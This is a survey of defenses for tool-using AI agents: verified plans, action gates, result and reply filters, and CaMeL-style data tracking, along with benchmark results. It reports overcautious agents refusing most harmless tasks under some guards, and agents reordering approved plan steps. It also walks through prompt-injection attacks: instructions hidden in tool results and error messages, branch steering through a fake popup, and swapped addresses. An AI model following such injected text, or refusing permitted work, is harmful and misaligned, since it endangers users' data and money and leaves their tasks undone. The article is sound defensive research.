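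The success rates are better evidence, since the benchmarks have their own tests for task completion. In retail, Opus completed 53.5% of tasks with no guard and 90.4% with Soteria. Blocking bad calls can't explain that rise. The unguarded agent often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human, whereas the plan specified which change to make.

That is a benefit of having a good plan, though, and not necessarily of proving anything about it. Soteria also had a library of sub-plans, which the other methods lacked.

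The ablation doesn't test the monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much the plan adds. Blocking alone might have gone badly. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a check blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. But Soteria's monitor sends the agent a message identifying the check it missed, which might be enough for the agent to recover.

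The nearest comparison is AgentSpec, a monitor without a plan that was given a translated version of the same rules. He, Desai and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. For this model, there is only weak evidence that a verified plan helps an agent complete more tasks, although AgentSpec still allowed about four violations per run.

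Soteria also lowered the raw completion rate on Toolathlon. Opus completed 30.2% of those tasks with no guard and 18.6% with Soteria, while Haiku fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. Soteria still had the higher success rate, because most of the unguarded completions broke a rule and so didn't count as successes. But many Toolathlon rules are housekeeping, such as listing a directory before writing a file, and a user might have been happy with some of the completions that broke them.

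### Steps that must come later

A plan proof can catch a missing follow-up step, which an action gate can't. One of Toolathlon's rules, for example, requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, to confirm the contents. A gate can enforce "read before you write" by blocking the write until the agent has read the file. It can't enforce "read after you write" this way, because the write itself breaks no rule, and if the agent then stops, there is no later call to block.

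Computer scientists call the first kind of rule a safety property and the second a liveness property. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) recounts that Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some liveness properties. A developer could partly enforce the liveness rule by holding back the agent's final reply until the agent has read the file, but that won't help if the agent has crashed or run out of budget.

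A plan already contains the agent's later steps, so a verifier can look for them. Soteria's formula requires every write in the log to have a later read of the same file, and the verifier tests the formula at the end of each route through the plan. A plan without the read fails this check before the agent has written anything.

The unguarded agents often skipped this step. In one Toolathlon task, Gemini 3 Flash fetched a list of experiments, wrote a results file and stopped. Over the 43 tasks, it made 281 writes and 685 reads unguarded, compared with 62 writes and 658 reads under Soteria.

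The assurance holds only if the agent finishes the plan. If the agent deviates from it or the network fails after the write, nobody checks the file. Soteria's monitor looks for unfulfilled duties when the task ends, but by then it can only detect the omission. Reading the file back also doesn't guarantee that the agent will notice a mistake in it.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, apply the same idea to an agent that handles security alerts. One of their rules says that if the agent opens an incident ticket, it must later resolve the ticket or escalate it:

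AG(open ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

Here A means "on every route", G means "at every point" and F means "at some point from then on". A program called a model checker explores the plan's possible routes and returns any that break the rule. The planner can use these routes to fix the plan.

In a small test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified checker that examined each call separately caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose rules that per-call checks can't enforce, so the test illustrates the difference but doesn't show how often it matters. More usefully, the team found that they could move 22 of the 28 policies on consequential actions in CaMeL, the run-time defense that CaMeLoT extends, to the planning stage. The other six depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

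### Checking where the data comes from

A plan can have the right steps in the right order and still send money to a thief, if the account number comes from a forged invoice. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, check for this by labelling every value in a plan for confidentiality (C) and integrity (I), meaning how secret it is and how far the system can trust it. With simple ranked labels, data may flow from a source to a destination only if

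C(source) ≤ C(destination) and I(source) ≥ I(destination).

The destination must be cleared for data as secret as the data it receives, and the data must be at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. A value built from several others gets the highest secrecy level and the lowest trust level among them.

Suppose the plan is to open an invoice, extract the account number and pay that account. The invoice comes from outside, so the account number has low integrity, even after a language model processes it. The payment tool requires high integrity, so SPA rejects the plan before the agent opens the invoice. SPA also tracks integrity through decisions. If the plan pays only when an email contains the word "approved", the payment inherits the email's low integrity even if the user typed in the account number.

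SPA's planner gets one attempt per request, with no repairs, because Girrens and Wang don't want an unsafe plan to be revised until it passes. This is a fair worry about Soteria too, where eight retries with feedback give the planner more chances to accidentally find a loophole in a formula.

SPA shows how much a strict check can reduce an agent's utility. Girrens and Wang tested it with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks with optional prompt injections. Before the data-flow check was added, fixing the plan in advance held attacks to 4 successes in 949 attempts (0.4%). The check stopped those four, but utility fell from 53% to 29%, and the check stopped about 53% of all runs.

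People often want an agent to act on outside information, but this rule treats a genuine invoice the same as a forged one. SPA also assumes that the user's request is honest and that the developer has labeled every tool correctly. If a tool's integrity requirement is too low, a forged account number can pass the check.

### Checking the workflow instead of the plan

Some developers write a graph of which steps can follow which, and let the model choose among the possible routes. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks that graph once, before anybody uses the agent. The tool extracts the graph automatically from workflows built with any of four common frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK).

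Agentproof runs six structural checks for problems such as steps that lead nowhere and loops with no exit. In one example, an agent sorts incoming email, but the developer forgot to connect the "draft reply" step for normal messages to the "send" step. Those replies would never go out, and a run-time filter would have nothing to block.

An optional check tests whether a person always reviews a sensitive action. The software deletes every human step from the graph and looks for a route that still reaches the sensitive tool. If it finds one, the agent could take that route without human approval. The default check is much weaker because it tests only whether the graph contains a human step anywhere.

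Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves. Five had structural defects and ten had no human step. The researchers had planted defects, so these figures don't measure how common such mistakes are in practice.

Agentproof can also test rules about order, but it enforces required later steps less strictly than Soteria or CaMeLoT. Its rule "if a, then later b" fails only if a happens again before b. One sample policy, labelled "deploy approval", requires approval after deployment. An agent satisfies it even if it deploys software once and never gets approval, or gets approval only after the software is live. As with Soteria's compensation rule, a plan can pass a correct check of the formula without serving the policy's purpose.

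The results also depend on how faithfully the graph represents the agent. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would classify a human step called "manager sign-off" as a model step. It treats every branch as possible, which can produce false alarms about routes the agent would never take. It doesn't examine what the model writes at any step. If an agent adds steps or other agents while it works, as some frameworks allow, the developer has to run the checks again on the new graph.

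## How do filters on actions, tool results and replies work?

Even when an agent follows a verified plan, a language model still fills in arguments, reads results and writes the reply. Filters check the arguments, results and reply as the agent works. Action gates check an action after the model proposes it but before it runs, so they are "post-hoc" only relative to the proposal. Result filters and reply filters usually act after a tool has run.

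### What an action gate reads and returns

*StepGuard* describes a gate that is a language model with 4 billion parameters. Before each tool call, the model receives the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, the history of earlier calls and results, and the proposed call with its arguments. It classifies the call as safe or unsafe, and separately identifies whether the input contains a source of risk and what kind.

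StepGuard reports its verdict separately from the risk source because an agent can encounter an attack and still behave safely. In one test case, a user asked an agent to publish a trading signal for Tesla shares and added an instruction to post that the company was under investigation for fraud. The agent published only the genuine signal. StepGuard labeled the agent's behavior safe but listed the malicious instruction as a risk source.

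*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced TS-Guard, a gate that reads much the same material but answers three questions in order. It judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is connected to an injected instruction, and whether the call itself is safe, controversial or unsafe. During training, its reward starts at 1, and each wrong answer subtracts one third. If the hotel's cancellation terms had tricked the booking agent into refunding a stranger's card, the right answers would be "no", "yes" and "unsafe", and anyone reading the log would know that the problem came from an injected instruction.

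Some agents operate a computer by clicking and typing. To check their actions, *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gave guard models the user's instruction, a screenshot, a structured description of the screen and the next action, but no history. The guard labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. "Unrelated" covers harmless actions that don't advance the task, which would otherwise have to be labelled allowed or unsafe.

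JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), checks an agent only when it tries to change records, give up or hand the customer to a human. Before deployment, a language model turns the company's policy into yes/no questions, a rule for combining the answers, and code that works out facts such as dates and amounts from tool results. At run time, a model called Kev gives each question a probability. JevAct flags a call if the code finds a violation or the answers break the rule.

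For these calls, JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so it tends to let doubtful calls through. If Kev gave a 20% probability that the customer had asked for a cancellation, JevAct would still count the answer as "yes".

### Training a gate to judge the action

A record of a successful attack usually contains both a malicious instruction and a bad action. A guard trained on such records could learn to flag anything that contains suspicious text. It would then stop an agent that had noticed the attack and was properly continuing its task.

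To prevent this, StepGuard's developers built StepGen, which generates training examples in groups of four. The table illustrates one group with the booking agent, using an example that is not from the training data.

| Version | What the agent has read | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe** | Cancellation terms with a hidden instruction to pay €180 to an outside account | Pays the outside account |
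| **Refuse** | The same terms | Declines to make the payment and explains why |
| **Aware** | The same terms | Points out the instruction, ignores it and refunds the customer |
| **Benign** | Ordinary terms, in a separate task | Makes a legitimate refund with the same payment tool |

The first three versions are identical up to the risky step, and StepGen regenerates only what follows. One continues with an unsafe action and two with safe ones, so the guard can't classify all three correctly without checking what the agent does. If the guard treats every use of a payment tool as dangerous, it will get the benign version wrong.

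StepGen starts by choosing a risk source, a type of failure, a type of harm and between 8 and 15 tools. A language model writes a scenario with exactly one first unsafe action, then simulates the agent and most of the tools. Automatic checks discard most of the output. In one batch, 1,630 of 5,250 groups passed. The final training set had 7,000 examples, split evenly between single proposed actions and full records, and between safe and unsafe.

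Like Safiron, StepGuard had a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO. After the first stage, it judged 91.1% of unsafe test examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The developers therefore changed the second stage to give more weight to whichever class was doing worse. StepGuard's version of GRPO multiplies each answer's relative score, A, by two weights:

A′ = c × ω × A

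The weight c corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples in a batch. The weight ω is 1 for the class with higher accuracy and roughly 1 + 2 × (accuracy gap) for the other, up to a cap. If accuracy on safe examples is 20 percentage points lower, ω is about 1.4 for safe examples and 1 for unsafe ones. With this change, StepGuard raised fewer false alarms than under ordinary GRPO, with accuracy on safe examples of 78.4% rather than 75.3%, but missed slightly more dangers, with accuracy on unsafe examples of 86.4% rather than 88.3%.

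It is unclear how much the shared beginnings contribute, because the developers did not compare matched beginnings with unmatched ones. The argument for matching therefore rests mainly on its logic. The developers did test the benign examples separately and found that they raised F1, a score that combines missed dangers and false alarms, from 69.2 to 75.2 on one benchmark. They also tested the value of labelling partial records.

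StepGuard still makes the mistakes that this training was meant to prevent. Of its 307 false alarms in the tests, 134 were legitimate uses of sensitive tools and 79 were suspicious situations that the agent had handled safely, together 69% of the total. There might have been many more without the paired examples, but a gate like this is still likely to raise false alarms about payments and deletions.

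### Can an auditor serve as a gate?

A trajectory auditor reviews a finished record, including the outcome, whereas a gate checks a proposed action before the outcome is known. *StepGuard* compares the same guards in both roles, using three benchmarks of finished records and two of single proposed actions. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Guard | Finished records | Single proposed actions |
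|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (4B) | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 76.4% | 60.8% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, with no guard training | 70.5% | 79.3% |

AgentDoG, tested here in its first version, was trained to diagnose finished records. It was built on Qwen3-4B, so the last row shows roughly what that training changed. The score rose 3.6 percentage points on records and fell 26.8 points on proposed actions. AgentDoG caught 98.8% of the unsafe actions but passed only 26.5% of the safe ones, so as a gate it would block nearly three out of four harmless calls.

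Because the two columns use different benchmarks, a difference within a row could partly reflect how hard the cases were. But Qwen3-4B did better on actions than on records, so the actions weren't simply harder. More likely, an auditor learns to check how an episode ended, and when it sees only an attack and a proposed next step, there is no ending to indicate that the episode was safe.

TS-Guard was trained on single steps and shows the opposite pattern. It also had an advantage in the second column because its developers created both benchmarks there. On 100 complete, hand-checked records from an NVIDIA dataset, TS-Guard scored 56%, AgentDoG 57% and StepGuard 82%.

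These results are a good reason not to deploy an auditor as a gate just because it scores well on finished records. StepGuard suggests that one small model can both audit finished records and act as a gate if it is trained for both.

Filters designed for harmful text can miss unsafe actions that contain no offensive words, such as a transfer to a thief's account. Qwen3-Guard flagged none of the unsafe actions in the benchmark based on prompt injection, though its accuracy was 71.1% because that share of the actions was safe. On the benchmark built around openly harmful requests, however, Qwen3-Guard scored 80.0% and StepGuard 73.8%. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful requests to StepGuard's training raised its score on that benchmark by 8.3 points, so the gap seems to come largely from its training data.

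### Results with a running agent

The StepGuard paper also tests several gates in front of a working agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The benchmarks AgentDojo and AgentDyn test prompt injection. AgentDyn's tasks are longer, and their outside material includes some instructions that the agent should follow. AgentHarm gives the agent malicious requests from the user and scores how far it gets with them.

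| Benchmark and measure | No gate | TS-Guard | StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attack success | 25.1% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo: utility | 89.7% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn: attack success | 21.2% | 13.8% | 9.3% |
| AgentDyn: utility | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm: harmful-task score | 22.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| AgentHarm: harmless tasks completed | 70.9% | 58.4% | 52.8% |

Averaged over AgentDojo and AgentDyn, StepGuard cut the attack success rate from about 23% to 5%, a relative reduction of 77.3%, while utility fell by 2.8 percentage points. Its results were excellent on AgentDojo but more ordinary on AgentDyn, where it stopped just over half of the attacks that would have succeeded and utility fell by 6.6 points. The average excludes AgentHarm, where the agent completed 18 percentage points fewer harmless tasks with StepGuard.

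A guard's accuracy on single actions can be a poor guide to its effect over a whole task. The best guard that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of 324 actions correctly. They then used it as a gate on 45 tasks in which the request was harmless but something on the computer made it risky to carry out. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser also contains other history that should be kept. The agent completed 17 of the 45 tasks unsafely without the gate and 15 with it. The gate turned one unsafe run into a safe success and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted a run that had succeeded without it.

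The guard had already done poorly on these hazards in the single-action test, where it judged only 50% of actions from such tasks correctly. The user never tells the agent to keep the rest of the history, so the guard has to infer that from the situation, as the agent should have done.

### Blocking an action or asking for a revision

A gate that rejects a call can end the task, or it can send the agent a message and let it try again. StepGuard replaces the blocked call with a prompt to reconsider, but doesn't show the agent StepGuard's reasoning.

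Mou and colleagues argue for feedback because a real task often mixes the user's legitimate instructions with an attacker's. Ending the task stops the attack but leaves the user's work unfinished. With TS-Guard's feedback, agents made 65% fewer harmful tool calls on average and completed about 10% more of the users' tasks under prompt injection. Completion can rise because feedback can return an agent to its task after a successful injection has distracted it.

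*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third verdict for these mixed cases. Its guard, Tri-Guard, returns "proceed", "refuse" or "update". An "update" comes with an explanation of what is wrong and what the agent should still do for the user. Tri-Guard is an action gate because it reads the agent's reasoning and next action at every step, though Sun and colleagues describe it as checking plans.

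Tri-Guard is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained using feedback written by GPT-5.4. The table compares the two models as guards in the same system when the attack was hidden in a tool's result. Its figures are averages over four agents.

| Guard | Attack success | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 41.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 5.4% | 26.5% | 53.2% |
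| Tri-Guard | 7.8% | 72.7% | 16.1% |

The untrained guard was slightly better at stopping attacks, largely because it made agents refuse so much. Training nearly tripled the share of users' tasks completed but let through 2.4 percentage points more attacks. When the attack was in the user's own message, training raised the attack success rate more, from 5.6% to 13.0%. An operator who handles bank transfers might reasonably prefer the untrained guard.

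The agent needs more than a chance to revise. When Sun and colleagues put TS-Guard into the same loop with a Qwen3-32B agent, attack success fell to 4.2%, but the agent refused 94.6% of the time and completed only 0.6% of the users' tasks. With Tri-Guard, attack success was 6.1% and the agent completed 61.6% of the tasks, probably because Tri-Guard's feedback tells the agent which part of its task is still legitimate.

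Revision can also correct ordinary mistakes. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three checks that run before each tool call. One looks for invalid arguments, another for a necessary tool that the agent has skipped, and the third for redundant or irrelevant calls. The paper calls the checks "rule-based", but a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, makes all three judgments.

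Without the checks, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of 580 scenarios. With them, it succeeded in 30 of those 151 (19.9%) and failed 2 of the 429 it had previously passed (0.5%). The 0.5% is a per-task rate that counts only false alarms that made the agent fail the task. If a check wrongly rejected a call but the agent found another way to finish, the scenario still counted as a success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and scored the results, so the scoring may miss some of the same errors as the checks, though its scores agreed with human judgments in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

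Four-fifths of the failures remained. The most common kind for this agent, at 46%, was leaving out a required tool call. If the missing call is the last one, a gate has nothing to block. JevAct partly covers this gap by checking for required troubleshooting steps that the agent hasn't settled when it tries to give up on a technical support problem. If JevAct finds any, it sends the agent back.

Across eight models, JevAct raised the share of telecom support tasks solved in all three attempts by an average of 16.9 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. *Think Before You Act* attributes this pattern to the check on giving up, but only tentatively, because the experiment tested the whole system at once. On airline tasks, where results were mixed, the developers turned that check off because it would have flagged 26% of hand-offs in conversations the agent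 had otherwise handled correctly.

These systems also differ in what happens if the agent keeps proposing something the gate rejects.

| Gate | Revisions allowed | If the last revision doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OSGuard | 2 | The task ends and counts as a failure |
| Tri-Guard | 3 | The run ends without the action |
| GuardianAgentBench | 2 | The call stays blocked and a person receives an alert |
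| JevAct | 2 for changes to records, 1 for giving up | The last revision runs without another check |

With Tri-Guard, 93.4% of cases were resolved within one more revision after an "update", and only 2.5% reached the limit. The choice still matters for security. JevAct's rule is sensible if the agent is honest and the judge is sometimes wrong, because a mistaken check can't block the agent forever. But under the same rule, an agent hijacked by a prompt injection could get a harmful call through by repeating it, although JevAct's second message tells the agent to reply to the user instead.

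### Filtering what a tool returned

Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, studied a result filter for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In this design, the agent writes a short program that calls several tools. The program runs in an isolated environment, and the agent receives only its final result or an error message. After an error, the agent writes a new program.

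This lets an attacker insert instructions through error messages. In one test, a user asked for a list of people with access to door C. A malicious tool returned the layout of the database as expected, then raised an error containing instructions to create an administrator account and give it full access. The agent's next program did both before running the user's query. The isolated environment didn't prevent this because the agent was allowed to use all of the tools involved.

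Felendler and colleagues' filter, called a post-execution semantic gate, gives each result or error message to a second language model before the agent reads it. This model checks whether the result fits the user's request and the code's purpose, and whether the text contains anything resembling an instruction. If the result fails either check, the software keeps it out of the agent's context. In the door example, the first program has already run by then, but it only read the database's layout. The filter can still prevent the second program, which would do the damage.

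A result filter can therefore prevent corrupted next steps and remove private data that the agent might repeat in a later message. But if the first program had created the administrator account, the filter could only have read the confirmation, after the account existed. This risk is greater here than in an ordinary agent loop because a program may make many calls before it returns a single result.

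Wrong data is harder to catch than planted instructions. In another of the tests, the agent asked a tool for Emma's passkey and received John's. Its program then used that passkey to look up which doors Emma could open, and returned the doors John could open. The output looked like a good answer and contained no suspicious text.

A filter also has to let useful instructions through. If the hotel's terms include an instruction to email the front desk about late cancellations, the agent should probably follow it. Removing everything that sounds like an order would make the agent safer from injection but less able to do its job.

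Felendler and colleagues report that their defenses blocked all four of their demonstration attacks in every trial. But the defenses also included code checks, a filter on tool descriptions and the isolated environment, so the trials don't show how much the result filter contributed. The researchers didn't test attackers who knew about the defenses. Such an attacker could disguise an order as a fact, for example by writing that queries fail unless an administrator account exists.

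### Filtering the reply

A simple reply filter checks only the text of the agent's answer. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a filter that also checks the agent's tool calls and their results, using a newer version of the AgentDoG auditor. The software records these calls and results, then holds back the draft reply while AgentDoG checks it with the full record. The software sends the reply to the user if AgentDoG classifies the record as safe, and blocks it otherwise.

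The developers say they check just before the reply because checking every call would slow down long tasks, and because the common agent frameworks all allow a check there, though they differ in which other points they support. This placement also suits AgentDoG's training, because by then it has a nearly complete record to read.

It also means the filter can prevent only harm that the reply itself would do. *AgentDoG 1.5* acknowledges this and restricts its main tests to cases where the reply would do the harm. It keeps only 35 cases from one benchmark, CIK-Bench, because many of the original attacks did their damage earlier, through the agent's actions. The table shows how often an unsafe reply still reached the user.

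| Benchmark | No filter | Llama-Guard-3 (8B) | AgentDoG 1.5 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| AgentHazard | 109 of 260 | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench | 33 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

The AgentHazard cases are leaks of hidden prompts, tool descriptions and other internal information. A reply filter is well placed to stop such leaks because the secret stays inside the system until the user receives the answer. AgentDoG blocked about a third of them. Llama-Guard-3, which looks for harmful content, blocked none, but it did about as well as AgentDoG on the other two benchmarks. The evaluation measured unsafe replies and speed but not false alarms, so we can't tell from these figures whether the filter is usable.

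The ClawSafety result needs a more cautious reading. Its cases involve financial operations, and a reply counts as unsafe if it indicates that the agent has completed a harmful one. If the filter blocks that reply, the case counts as a success, even though blocking the reply doesn't reverse any transfer the agent has already made.

Withholding the announcement could even make things worse. If the booking agent has refunded a stranger's card, its reply may be the customer's first chance to notice. A filter that blocks such a reply should also alert someone who can try to recover the money. AgentDoG's system includes a dashboard where operators can trace a blocked reply to the tool calls behind it, but this helps only if someone is monitoring the dashboard.

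## Which harms arise after a plan has been approved?

A reviewer approves a plan based on the user's request and what the planner already knew. The agent then reads documents, fills in values and runs into unexpected situations, so even a sound plan can cause harm. The booking agent could go wrong in five ways.

| What goes wrong | What the booking agent does |
|---|---|
| A tool returns hidden instructions | The hotel's terms contain a line telling AI agents to email the customer's details to an outside address, and the agent adds that call |
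| Bad data fills an argument the plan left open | The plan says to refund "whatever the terms allow", and the agent reads last year's terms and refunds €180 instead of €90 |
| The environment differs from what the planner assumed | The customer has two bookings for Friday, and the agent cancels the wrong one |
| The executor departs from the plan | The agent cancels the booking before reading the terms |
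| The agent replans and nobody reviews the new plan | The payment service is down, so the agent emails the customer's card number to the hotel and asks it to pay the refund |

### Why a fixed plan stops new calls

Prompt injection works on an ordinary agent because the model that reads the tool results also chooses the next call. Once the hotel's terms are in its prompt, the model may follow the instruction hidden in them as well as the customer's request.

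With a fixed plan, the planner chooses the calls before that text arrives and can write them as a short program for ordinary software to run. The program stores the hotel's terms as the value of a variable. An instruction in those terms to send an email has no effect, because no line of the program sends one.

Engineers call this property control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

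A plan can have branches, and untrusted material can influence which one the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They showed an advertisement that looked like a cookie popup to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The plan sensibly included dealing with cookie popups, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on an attacker's site without leaving the plan.

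### "Email the report to the address in this document"

Suppose a user gives an agent this request, and a reviewer approves a plan with four steps:

1. Read the document.
2. Find the email address in it.
3. Open the report.
4. Send the report to that address.

An attacker who can edit the document might add "delete the shared folder". This fails because the plan has no step that deletes anything. But if the attacker replaces the address with their own, step 2 returns that address and step 4 sends them the report, even though the agent has followed the approved plan exactly.

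Foerster and colleagues distinguish control flow (which calls run, in what order and under what conditions) from data flow (the values that go into those calls and conditions). A fixed plan protects only the control flow.

Restricting the agent's network access doesn't solve this either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that allows an agent to send email will also let through a plausible-looking email containing sensitive data.

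### How CaMeL follows the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, addresses this gap by recording where each value came from. It uses two language models. The privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a Python program, but never receives what the tools return. The quarantined model processes the untrusted material but has no tools. Nikolaou and colleagues say it converts that material into a constrained, structured form, such as a list of client names from an email.

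An interpreter runs the program, tracks which sources each value depends on, and gives each value permissions, called capabilities, such as who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments against the operator's security policies. This check is an action gate, and it is "post-hoc" only in that it comes after the model has proposed the call.

In the report example, the interpreter records that the address came from the document and that only the finance team may read the report. Suppose a policy allows private data to be sent only to people who may read it. When the program reaches step 4, the interpreter blocks the email because the attacker isn't on the finance team.

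The interpreter doesn't check whether an address is genuine. If the document correctly gave the address of an outside auditor, the same policy would block that email too, until somebody added the auditor to the list of permitted readers. SPA, which labels data in a plan before the plan runs, has a similar problem. CaMeL has the advantage of applying the policy once the address is known, so a policy like this one can allow an email to a colleague on the finance team even though the address came from an untrusted document.

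The tracking also has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues report another team's finding that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value labelled trusted even when an untrusted condition helped determine it.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that in the original tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than simpler defenses such as limiting the agent's tools or marking untrusted text, with a comparatively modest loss of utility. Later tests have shown larger losses.

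In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL with four 2026 models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, in which agents read web pages and send messages. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks, depending on the model, with its security policies turned off, and 4 to 6 with them on. Most of the loss therefore came from the policies' rules about data rather than from fixing the plan in advance.

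Zhou and colleagues' own system, ELBA, lets the agent read data before deciding what to do next, but lowers the agent's privileges to match the least trusted source it has read. ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks with policies on. It took about three times as long to run as CaMeL.

The models resisted all the attacks in this test even without policies, so the test measured the policies' drawbacks but not their benefit. To simulate a stronger attacker, Zhou and colleagues forced the parts of ELBA that read outside data to follow any planted instruction. Between 16% and 42% of the attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them.

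Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much a fixed plan alone reduces task completion. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with a coordinating agent to delegate the work, and ran CaMeL without security policies. The table gives the share of harmless tasks completed.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
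| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, CaMeL reduced its success rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%. Success rates generally fell less for newer models, probably because they are better at anticipating what a program will need to handle. Most failures occurred because the agent committed to a plan before seeing the data, so it couldn't add a call that the data turned out to require.

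The last column is for a successor to CaMeL that fixes a weakness in systems with several agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and an attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. Each agent followed its own plan, but the messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a call that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

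Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving planner never reads the data. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

No attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL reduced utility with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every frontier model in a large public test. An action gate can defend the same kind of task with much less overhead, as *StepGuard* found on AgentDojo, but a trained judge isn't guaranteed to stop a new attack.

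The loss of utility also depends on what happens after a refusal. Once an agent has read something untrusted, strict tracking can block many of its later calls and leave it no way to finish the task. *APPA* (2026) presents a system that guides the agent toward a permitted way to continue, and reports utility of 64.2% to 91% and no successful attacks in 1,320 guarded runs. We can't compare these figures directly with CaMeL's because the tasks were different.

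### When the plan doesn't fit the situation

A plan can also fail without an attacker. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an agent sometimes couldn't get data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a different machine or period instead. The coordinating agent's program had no step to check for this, so it could continue with the wrong data.

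A planner can build checks into the plan in advance. Foerster and colleagues' planner writes programs that observe the screen and verify an assumption, such as "a cookie banner is visible", before acting. The resulting plans averaged 213 lines of code, with 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run on any given attempt. With these plans, agents kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance on a computer-use benchmark. But few people could properly review a plan with 40 branches, so this approach probably needs an automated reviewer.

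The executor may not follow the approved plan. In one experiment in *From Plan to Action* (2026), the researchers told coding agents to fix a bug before writing a test that reproduces it. The agents tended to switch to an order that suited their work better. Overall success barely changed, so this did little harm. But an agent that reorders steps for efficiency might also act before a safety check, such as by cancelling before it reads the terms. Soteria's agents still broke airline rules under verified plans until its researchers added a run-time monitor.

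### Harmless skills can lead to harmful actions

Many agents load skills, which are instruction files for common procedures such as publishing a post or changing a server setting. If an agent loads one after a reviewer has approved its plan, it may behave differently than it did when it wrote the plan.

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how harmless skills affect an agent's response to harmful requests. They gave five models the same requests with and without relevant skills, using 316 pairs of harmless and harmful requests from three benchmarks. The skills came from successful work on harmless tasks and contained no malicious instructions.

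On average, skills raised accuracy on harmless requests by 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the unsafe action rate, the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one unsafe action, by 10.3 points. This rate rose for every model on every benchmark. In one case, a user asked an agent to microwave a cellphone. The agent refused when it had no skills, but with them it put the phone in and turned the microwave on, despite recognizing the danger.

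The procedures themselves seem largely responsible. The average unsafe action rate was 53.4% with relevant skills, compared with 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. Removing the step-by-step instructions from the skills also reduced unsafe actions on all three benchmarks.

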